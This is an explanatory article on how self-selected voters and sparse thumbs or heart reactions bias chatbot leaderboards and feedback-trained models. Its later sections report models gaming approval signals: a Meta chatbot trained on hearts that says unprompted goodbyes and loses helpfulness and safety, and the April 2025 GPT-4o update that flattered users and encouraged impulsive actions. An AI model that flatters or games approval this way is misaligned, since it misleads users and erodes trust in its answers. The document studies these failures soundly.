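Take one pair of models and a target population of $N$ people. Let $Y_i$ equal 1 if person $i$ would prefer model A and 0 if they would prefer model B, and let $R_i$ equal 1 if that person votes. If $n$ people vote, the share of the population that takes part is $f = n/N$. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) showed that the voters' average differs from the whole population's average by exactly

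$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between taking part and preferring A across the whole population. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when the population splits evenly and zero when everyone agrees.

The proof is short. The voters' average is the population mean of $R_iY_i$ divided by $f$. Subtracting $\bar Y_N$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. A covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

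$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)}{f} = \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f}$$

which simplifies to Meng's formula. Because this is only algebra, it holds however people came to vote, provided that each recorded vote is the voter's real preference.

Suppose that Arena's 90,000 early voters stand in for a billion chatbot users, who split evenly between A and B, and that $\rho$ is 0.001. The middle factor is about 105, so the error is 0.001 × 105 × 0.5, or 5.3 percentage points. A then leads by 37 Elo points when the models should tie. Meng also works out how large a simple random sample would typically be this far off:

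$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

In the example, this comes to 90 people. The usual formula for effective sample size would not reveal the problem. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula ignores any selection bias that remains.

When so few people vote, even a correlation of 0.001 requires a clear difference in behaviour. In the example, about 99 in every million people who prefer A vote, compared with 81 in every million who prefer B, so people who prefer A are 24% more likely to vote. That could easily happen if, say, AI enthusiasts preferred A.

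Suppose the site grows to 10 million voters and people who prefer A are still 24% more likely to vote. The error stays at 5.3 points and the votes are still only as informative as 90 random respondents, because the correlation has risen to about 0.011. If the correlation had stayed at 0.001, the votes would be as informative as about 10,000 random respondents. Growth therefore reduces the error only if it brings in people with different tastes.

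Meanwhile, the confidence interval shrinks as votes accumulate. With 90,000 votes, the error is about 30 times the standard error an analyst would report, and with 10 million it is more than 300 times. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same pattern for close elections, where the error, measured in reported standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, meaning that larger datasets mislead us more surely.

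A random sample avoids the problem because chance decides who takes part. This keeps the correlation between people's opinions and whether they take part at around one divided by the square root of the population, or 0.00003 for a billion people.

The votes alone are not enough to calculate $\rho$, because the record includes only people who voted. The calculation also requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

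### The vaccination surveys

Chatbot preferences have no equivalent of election day. The closest measured case comes from surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, which researchers could check against official records. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

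| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

Harvard (2021) reported that the Facebook survey put the share of vaccinated adults at 70% when the official figure was 53%. In April, its 250,000 weekly responses were less informative than a random sample of 10. With roughly 255 million adults in the US, a correlation of only about 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to cause a 17-point error. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

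All three surveys weighted their answers to match the population. The Facebook survey weighted by age, gender and location, but not by education or race. Even after weighting, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of US adults. These people were vaccinated less often, so underrepresenting them raised the survey's estimate of the vaccination rate.

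But correcting for education would have removed only about 3 points of an error that was already 11 points. In late March, Household Pulse recorded vaccination rates of 39% for people with a high school education, 44% for those with some college, 54% for four-year graduates and 67% for postgraduates. Applying these rates to the Facebook survey's mix of education levels gives 49.6%, and applying them to the population's mix gives 46.5%.

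Household Pulse shows the same limit. It weighted by education, race, age and sex, but its estimate was still 14 points too high in May. Weighting assumes that within each group, those who answer resemble those who don't. If vaccinated graduates were more willing to answer a government survey than unvaccinated graduates, giving graduates their correct share wouldn't correct for that. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence also contributed. Neither large survey asked about party or weighted for where people lived within a state.

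Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Ipsos invites people to its panel by post from a list of addresses and lends a tablet to those without internet access. When the researchers reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey, its error rose only from 1 point to 2. Careful recruitment does not guarantee that a small survey will be accurate, though, and two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

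The Facebook survey's international version had a similar problem in India. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, it was off by an average of 37 points, while a survey about a tenth of its size was off by 14.

### When biased data still give a good ranking

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They objected that Meng's formula covers only the error in an average, whereas they had built the survey to detect trends and compare places. If the survey overestimates vaccination by a similar amount in every state, it still ranks the states correctly.

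In their simulation, it would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people by summer 2021 to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the Facebook survey did in a week. A random sample of 10 people can't rank 50 states at all. Bradley and colleagues likewise found that the survey's ranking improved, with its rank correlation with the official order rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May. (A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.) In March, vaccination rates were similar across states, so the order was hard to get right even with unbiased data.

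This objection matters for Arena because a leaderboard is a ranking. Large leads should survive a moderate selection effect. The 37-point error in the earlier example can reverse a 10-point lead but not a 200-point one.

But the errors are less likely to cancel between models than between states. If AI enthusiasts like all chatbots more than other people do, their star ratings would be inflated, but a vote between two models already removes that shared bias. The remaining bias arises when voters favor one model over the other more than non-voters do. It distorts the ranking itself and matters most among the leading models, whose scores are close.

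### Careless votes

Meng's identity also assumes that people vote for the response they prefer. Some visitors come for the free chatbots and may click a button without reading both answers. Zhao and colleagues tested what such votes could do by replacing some of the 55,000 votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones. They then recalculated the ranks of three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
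|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved by five places. The researchers conclude that a small share of careless voters can make a leaderboard unreliable.

Most of this movement was probably chance. Llama 2 13B dropped two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which would be odd if careless voting pushed models in a consistent direction. The dataset's 64 models average about 1,700 battles each, so a few random votes can reorder models with similar scores. On a leaderboard with far more votes per model, the same share of random votes would change ranks much less.

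What more votes can't undo is the shrinking of gaps between models. If a share $c$ of votes is random, a true win rate of $p$ appears as

$$(1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{2}$$

If 10% of votes are random, a 60% win rate becomes 59%, and a lead of 70 Elo points becomes 63. Finding the better of two closely matched models then takes about 23% more votes. Random votes are much less harmful than a selection effect, which can put the wrong model first. They could still change the order if people were more careless about some kinds of prompt than others, as with position effects.

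Zhao and colleagues chose the 10% for illustration and note that no study has examined how the average visitor to such a site behaves. The founders' data give a rough upper estimate of the share of random votes. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge a random sample of Arena battles, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. The students preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 88% of battles on average, compared with 81% for Arena's voters. When GPT-4 Turbo faced GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 86% and 76%. If random votes explained the whole difference, they would make up 18% of the votes in the first comparison and 27% in the second. The real share is probably lower, because a sincere voter can also miss a factual error.

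Careless votes are hard to remove. Arena's method for finding abnormal users compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It was tested on 25 normal users and 25 abnormal ones (one had typed "hi" 100 times). A strict setting caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight normal users. The normal users had each cast at least 50 votes, far more than a typical visitor casts.

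Careful voters can also disagree, so disagreement with other voters doesn't show that someone was careless. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement was little better than chance on many of the criteria.

### The HUMAINE panel

One alternative is to recruit voters and record who they are. HUMAINE, the study by Petrova and colleagues, paid 23,404 people £9 an hour to compare 28 language models. The participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. They fell into 22 groups, 10 in the US and 12 in the UK, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The groups overlapped, so a Hispanic Democrat under 35 belonged to several.

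Each participant sent at least three messages, each to the same two unnamed models, before judging them. Half of the conversations had six turns or more. An AI model screened for one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and the researchers removed the fewer than 1.6% of participants who received three warnings. Arena has no comparable control on its visitors' effort.

Participants gave five verdicts on each pair of models: on reasoning and task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and which model was better overall. The first four categories came from a pilot study, in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 measures that the researchers then grouped statistically. HUMAINE collected 119,890 verdicts from about 24,000 comparisons, an average of 63 comparisons for each of the 378 possible pairs. The system selected pairs more often when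 their outcome was uncertain, so some were compared many more times than others.

### The model behind its scores

HUMAINE's scores come from a Bradley-Terry model with two additions, one for ties and one for differences between groups. For a comparison of models A and B, the probabilities of the three outcomes are

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{e^{\eta}}{Z},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{Z},\qquad P(\text{B wins})=\frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}$$

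where $Z=e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu$ makes them add up to one. The number $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Between two equally good models, $\nu = 0.22$ gives ties in 10% of comparisons and $\nu = 3.7$ gives ties in 65%. These are about the rates that HUMAINE found for the overall verdict and for trust and safety. Ordinary conversations apparently gave people few chances to see a difference in safety.

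A's advantage, $\eta$, depends on who is judging:

$$\eta = (\theta_A-\theta_B)+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(\Delta u_A-\Delta u_B\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's base score, and $\Delta u$ is the sum of its adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. Suppose models A and B have equal base scores, but A has an adjustment of +0.3 among young judges and −0.3 among old judges. With $\nu = 0.22$, A wins 53% of comparisons among young judges and loses 37%, and these figures reverse among old judges.

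The model is hierarchical, meaning it uses the data to estimate the adjustments together, along with how much they usually vary. If there is little evidence about a group, its adjustment stays close to zero, which keeps a few unusual votes from creating a large apparent difference between groups.

The researchers then averaged each model's adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in census data, and added the result to the model's base score. This step, called post-stratification, corrects for HUMAINE having recruited similar numbers from each group so that small groups would have enough data. The published score is the number of points a model would earn against all 27 others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

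### How preferences differ by age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. That probability accounts for chance in the votes, but it depends on the assumptions of the statistical model and does not measure the preferences of people outside the panel.

Petrova and colleagues calculated how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Some of this is chance, because small errors can reorder models with close scores. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone probably can't explain why the shifts by age were about twice as large as the others.

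The clearest example is Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people. A website whose voters were mostly under 35 would therefore overrate Magistral compared with Gemini, and more votes from the same visitors would not fix this.

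Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons among the young and 45% among the old. If 80% of a site's voters are young, A's overall win rate is

$$0.8\times 60\% + 0.2\times 45\% = 57\%$$

and A leads by 49 Elo points. If only 30% of the target population is young, the correct figure is

$$0.3\times 60\% + 0.7\times 45\% = 49.5\%$$

and A trails by 3 points. Any site that knows its voters' ages can make this correction. It costs some precision, because each old voter now counts about nine times as much as each young one. With these weights, 1,000 votes are about as precise as 390 equally weighted ones.

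### What the weights leave out

HUMAINE's panel members also selected themselves. They joined Prolific to earn money from online studies, then chose one about chatbots. Paying people probably attracts some who would never visit Arena, but it doesn't attract people who avoid online studies.

The census weights also don't cover enthusiasm for AI, which probably affects both who takes part and what they like. Suppose that in the example every voter is an enthusiast, but only 20% of each age group are. Among everyone else, A's win rate is 10 points lower, at 50% for the young and 35% for the old. The true rates are then 52% and 37%, and the right answer for the target population is 41.5%:

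| Estimate | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw votes | 57.0% |
| Weighted by age | 49.5% |
| Whole target population | 41.5% |

Weighting by age removes 7.5 of the 15.5 points of error. The remaining 8 points make the result no more accurate than a random sample of about 38 people, no matter how many people vote. Household Pulse had the same problem with vaccination.

Meng's identity has a version for weighted data. It replaces $\rho$ with $\tilde\rho$, the correlation between opinion and each person's weight, which is zero for everyone who doesn't vote:

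$$\text{error} = \tilde\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f+CV^2}{f}} \times \sigma$$

$CV$ is the standard deviation of the voters' weights divided by their mean. In the example it is 1.25, which makes the middle factor about 1.6 times as large when few people take part. The weights therefore reduce the error only if they lower the correlation by more than about 38%. Here they lower it by roughly two thirds, so they reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

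Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they left out gender, education and social class. The vaccination surveys suggest that education could matter, since it affects who responds. Asking participants how often they use chatbots would also help, but the researchers would then need population figures on chatbot use, which the census does not record.

Another assumption is that group effects add up, so that being over 55 changes a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons among young left-wing people and old right-wing people, and 40% among the other two combinations. In a balanced panel, A wins 50% within each age group and each political group, so the model estimates no group differences and puts A at 50% overall. If the first two combinations make up 70% of the population, A's true win rate is 54%.

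The researchers tested this assumption with data on how often people declared ties. Depending on the country and the pair of traits, effects that didn't simply add up accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between groups. The largest such effect was 2 percentage points in the US and 8.5 in the UK, but some UK combinations had very few people, such as Black supporters of the Reform party, of whom there were 26. The test is also indirect, because two groups can declare ties equally often and still prefer different models.

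The researchers work for Prolific, which sells the kind of recruitment they recommend, so they have a commercial interest in showing that open websites give unreliable rankings. They have released the data, so others can check the calculations. Checking the panel itself would require an independent sample, such as people invited by post, a method Ipsos uses. Comparing HUMAINE's ranking with Arena's would not be enough, because the two also differ in the prompts people bring and how long they talk to the models.

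### Choosing raters by lottery

Earlier work had linked people's preferences to their personal details. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains people's conversations with several models, their scores for the responses and their answers to a survey about themselves. HUMAINE uses such information to rank models, but developers can also use it to choose whose preferences a model learns from.

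Sana, Wu and Wells did this with PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as for a citizens' assembly. The researchers set quotas to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Among the panels that met the quotas, they then ran a lottery designed to give the least likely rater the highest possible chance of selection. The largest panel they could form had 145 members.

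They tried two ways of using the lottery. The "Hard Panel" method draws one panel and trains only on its members' preferences. The "Soft Panel" method keeps everyone and weights each person by their chance of being drawn. Both adjust for how many comparisons each person made, so prolific raters don't dominate.

With a single trait, Soft Panel weighting is the same as post-stratification. Suppose 80 young and 20 old people have given ratings, and a panel of 10 must contain three young and seven old members. Each young person has a 3 in 80 chance of selection and each old person a 7 in 20 chance, so an old person's preferences count about nine times as much, the same ratio as in the earlier example. Like post-stratification, the lottery therefore relies on volunteers being typical of their group.

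The researchers trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on these preferences. They compared the models using 75 principles that a representative panel of Americans had helped write. Training on the Hard Panel ranked first under all six methods of combining the scores, and training on the Soft Panel beat training on the full, unweighted PRISM dataset. The differences were larger for bigger models.

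Soft Panel training's advantage over unweighted training is a more useful result than the Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel, because Soft Panel and unweighted training use the same raters. The Hard Panel's lead is harder to interpret. The paper proves that the Soft Panel's training objective is the average of the Hard Panel's over all possible draws, so neither represents the public better on average. The main experiments used only one Hard Panel draw, so its lead may be due to luck.

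The quotas also didn't require panel members to live in the US, so someone from another country could replace an American of the same age, religion and education, even if their views on chatbots differed. Finally, AI judges scored the models' answers against the 75 principles, so the experiment didn't test whether Americans would prefer answers from the models trained on representative panels.

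## Thumbs and reactions inside chatbots

HUMAINE paid people to give a verdict on every pair of models they compared. Ordinary chatbots offer only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and most users ignore them, so nearly all answers go unrated. The few ratings that developers get do come from real users with real tasks, and developers use them to compare versions of a model and to train new ones.

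### How rarely people rate

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. They sampled 372 people who had each made more than 10 requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. These people sent about 36,000 prompts and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. They rated at least one answer in 2% of conversations.

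Rates are similarly low on other services, though the studies count different things. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) reports 65 thumbs-down ratings in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant, or 0.16%. The users had volunteered to share their logs, so people who care less about improving the product may rate even less often. On Meta's chatbot, users can hold a finger on a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025).

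Suppose people rate 0.6% of answers and 80% of those ratings are positive. If everyone who didn't rate was dissatisfied, only the positive ratings count, and true satisfaction is 0.006 × 0.8, or 0.5%. If everyone who didn't rate was satisfied, it is 99.9%. In general, when people rate a share $f$ of the answers and a share $p$ of the ratings is positive, true satisfaction $s$ must satisfy

$$f p \;\le\; s \;\le\; f p + (1-f)$$

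These are called worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the missing ratings. The distance between them is $1-f$, the share of answers without a rating. With ten times as many users and the same 0.6% response rate, the range would be just as wide. Only a higher response rate or an assumption about the users who don't rate can narrow it.

A developer who reports 80% satisfaction is assuming that the people who rated are typical of those who didn't. The ratings can't confirm that, even though a true figure of 0.5% or 99.9% is implausible.

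### Two explanations for the same thumbs

Take 100,000 answers that received 280 thumbs up and 600 thumbs down. Only 32% of the ratings are positive. Here are two ways this could have happened:

| | Mostly satisfied users | Evenly divided users |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of them who rate | 0.4% | 0.56% |
| Thumbs up | 280 | 280 |
| Dissatisfied users | 30,000 | 50,000 |
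| Share of them who rate | 2% | 1.2% |
| Thumbs down | 600 | 600 |

Both explanations are plausible, since annoyed people may well click more often than contented ones. The ratings alone can't show which is right, because the analyst has only two counts from which to estimate three unknowns, the satisfaction rate and how often each group leaves a rating.

Inverse propensity weighting doesn't help either. With the rates in the left column, each thumbs up counts 250 times and each thumbs down 50 times, which gives 70% satisfaction. With the rates in the right column, the weights are about 179 and 83, which gives 50%. In the film example, we could detect a wrong propensity because the weights no longer added up to the number of possible ratings. Here both sets of weights add up to exactly 100,000, so we can't use that check to choose between them.

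An analyst could instead predict from the text of each answer whether anyone will rate it, and weight the ratings accordingly. If the text makes no difference, the prediction is 0.88% for every answer under either explanation, so the weighted result is still the raw 32%. Doubly robust estimation fails too, as in the example of listeners whose moods the analyst couldn't see. By Meng's identity, a correlation of only −0.08 between being satisfied and rating can turn 70% satisfaction into a measured 32%.

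A comparison of two models is still valid if an error affects both equally, but not if people are more willing to click for one than for the other. If satisfied users of a new version rate it 0.5% of the time instead of 0.4%, thumbs up rise from 280 to 350 even though the new version serves users no better.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

A Meta experiment shows what can happen when a developer trains on such reactions. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether new users came back. When a user's share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. Han and colleagues controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and come back more, whatever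 the chatbot answers.

The researchers then trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate the training data would have contained very few. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that users liked but didn't react to.

The researchers ran 10 versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The reward model's average predicted score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that the version produced among real users. This is strong evidence that the reward model could predict reactions, but it isn't evidence about users who never react.

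Next they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version and recorded about a million prompts for each:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
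|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive version. These intervals treat every prompt as independent. The true intervals are wider, because the researchers assigned users rather than prompts to each version, and some users probably give many hearts. The moderate version's gain may be due to chance, but the aggressive version's gain is too large for chance to explain.

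Training made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while its answers stayed about the same length. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't asked to leave.

The farewells show how selection gets into training. People often use a heart to end a conversation, and messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as others to get one. The chance of a heart is the product of two things:

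$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{user likes the message}) \times P(\text{user reacts} \mid \text{likes it})$$

A chatbot can earn more hearts if more users like its messages or if those who like them react more often. If 70% of users liked the baseline's messages, about 0.14% of those who did gave a heart. The 28% gain could mean that the share who liked the messages rose to 90%, or that it stayed at 70% and those users gave a heart 0.18% of the time. Random assignment shows that the new version caused the extra hearts, but not which explanation is right. The extra goodbyes and the lower helpfulness score suggest that at least part of the gain came from users who liked the messages clicking more often.

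Han and colleagues also found that the reward model penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give one a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both trained versions. They suggest that future training reward hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

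OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

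The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each of these changes had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

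Before release, a small group of users tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, gave more weight to the users' response, and released the update. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

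Neither account discusses how many people rate answers or how they differ from those who don't, and OpenAI has published no data that would show whether selection contributed. Selection could have produced the same result. For example, suppose 100,000 candid answers and 100,000 flattering ones each satisfy 70% of readers. Dissatisfied readers rate 2% of the time in both cases, but satisfied readers rate 0.4% of the time after a candid answer and 0.6% after a flattering one, perhaps because praise makes them more inclined to give a positive rating. Then 32% of the ratings on candid answers would be positive, compared with 41% on flattering ones. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour flattery even though readers liked both kinds equally.

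The other possibility is that most people enjoy flattery when they read it and only later find it unhelpful or insincere. In that case, the model would learn to flatter even if every user rated every answer. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback fits this explanation better, though both causes may have contributed.

OpenAI's user tests, which record thumbs, side-by-side choices and how much people use the model, could in principle help tell them apart. Usage covers everyone in the test, so if it also rose, a change in who clicks can't fully explain the results. OpenAI didn't say which of these measures had looked good.

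One of the remedies OpenAI announced was an optional early test for users who want to give direct feedback. This may catch obvious faults sooner, but the testers would again be volunteers. The plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses short-lived enthusiasm, but it would address selection only if OpenAI measures satisfaction among people who don't rate responses.

### Feedback in the next message

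Users often show what they think of an answer in their next message, for example by writing "This doesn't work" without pressing the thumbs-down button. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each follow-up prompt in Cider Chat. The model found negative sentiment in about 7% of all turns and positive sentiment in about 1%, together more than 13 times the number of turns with a rating.

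Hong and colleagues searched their 40,000 sessions for several signs of dissatisfaction:

| Sign | Cases |
|---|---|
| User repeats the request | 10,337 |
| User rephrases the request | 4,773 |
| User replies too quickly to have read the answer | 756 |
| User complains | 199 |
| User dismisses the answer | 187 |
| User clicks thumbs down | 65 |

Repeated and rephrased requests outnumber thumbs down by more than 230 to 1. Some of them must be harmless, since people also repeat a request to get a second version of a poem. The researchers used a language model to check the cases, but they had based their rules on what happened around explicit thumbs-down clicks, so the rules describe how dissatisfaction looks among the few people who click.

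This kind of feedback reduces the selection problem without removing it, because it depends on the user sending another message. A third of Cider Chat conversations consisted of a single prompt, and the last answer in any conversation gets no reply. The user may have left because the answer solved the problem or because they gave up. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of conversations ended right after a poor attempt to fix the problem, so silence does not always mean the answer worked.

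People also complain more readily than they praise, because a complaint may get them a better answer. Even if the classifier made no mistakes and sentiment always matched satisfaction, the Cider Chat figures would be consistent with any satisfaction rate between 1% and 93%, which is only slightly narrower than the range from thumbs.

The method is also hard to check against ratings, because only 32 turns had both a rating and a follow-up that wasn't neutral. The two were significantly related, but these turns come from the small minority of users who rate. In a separate check, the classifier agreed with human readers in 75% of cases. Users with more negative sentiment in one month were somewhat less likely to return the next, with a correlation of 0.15.

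In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 108 conversations from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. They marked every message that gave feedback on the previous answer, including requests to clarify or correct it. By this broad definition, the user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 Arena conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. Most of the feedback was negative.

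Finding such feedback automatically was much less reliable. On the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. A developer who trains on these labels therefore uses data shaped both by which users give feedback and by which messages the classifier flags.

Praise was a poor guide to good answers. The prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found people praising the model for complying with improper requests. Some Arena users praised it to coax it into further harmful answers. A model trained to earn praise would also learn from these people, who probably make up a larger share of those who praise than of all users.

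The researchers tried several ways of training on the feedback. Simply encouraging answers that had drawn praise and discouraging those that had drawn complaints gave mixed results. Vicuna 7B's score on MT-Bench stayed nearly the same, going from 6.09 to either 6.09 or 6.15. Its score on WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which service the conversations came from.

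They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers using the users' complaints, and trained Vicuna on the new versions. This raised the MT-Bench score to 6.68 or 6.86, but WildBench scores again fell below 26.0. Training on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch to randomly chosen prompts, without using the complaints, gave higher WildBench scores of 28.9 or 28.7. The content of a complaint can therefore be useful, but in this test, choosing prompts that people complained about had no clear advantage over choosing at random.

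Hong and colleagues also used feedback to rank models. They trained a reward model on about 17,000 answers with explicit feedback, and it predicted users' reactions correctly in 77% of test cases. They then used it to rate the answers of 26 language models to 4,900 prompts for which the original answer had drawn negative feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with 57% of its answers rated good, while GPT-5.5 had 41%. The ranking is a prediction of which models would please people who agreed to share their logs and gave feedback, on requests where an earlier answer had drawn a negative reaction.

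### Reward models that estimate who reacts

Some researchers have tried to build the correction into the reward model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider signals such as copying an answer in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. A user who copies an answer presumably liked it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or had no reason to copy it, as in casual conversation.

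Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates two numbers for every prompt and answer: the chance $p$ that the user likes it and the chance $t$ that a user would act on their opinion. An answer gets copied only if both happen. When nobody copies it, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

If 80% of users would like an answer, a user who doesn't copy it has a 78% chance of having liked it in casual conversation, where perhaps 10% of users who like an answer copy it. For a factual question, where perhaps 70% would copy it, the chance is 55%. The program uses these probabilities as labels for the uncopied answers, updates its estimates of $p$ and $t$, and repeats. Liang and colleagues treated unplayed songs in much the same way.

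Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. To estimate these probabilities, they assume that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user acts does not depend on whether they like the answer. This assumption fails in the two-explanations example, where dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. The method also assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike, for instance to show a colleague how bad it is.

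Even if both assumptions hold, only the product $p \times t$ can be estimated from the logs. When 8% of users copy a kind of answer, 80% may like it and 10% of those act, or 20% may like it and 40% of those act. The objective treats $p$ and $t$ symmetrically, so swapping them would fit the data equally well. Telling them apart depends on something other than the logs, such as the structure of the program or the earlier training of its underlying language model. In the main experiments, that model had already been trained as a reward model, which probably helped.

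The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known labels, hiding some of the positive ones to imitate missing reactions. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained, where 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | Missing reactions count as dislikes | IPW | Doubly robust | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
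| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

IPW and doubly robust estimation did badly because they were designed for explicit ratings, and the researchers adapted them by treating every missing reaction as a dislike. ImplicitRM's lead over the best other method is much smaller. When the researchers used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, ImplicitRM again came first. With Qwen2.5 7B, for example, 93% of answers on the HarmBench test were safe, compared with 84% when missing reactions counted as dislikes.

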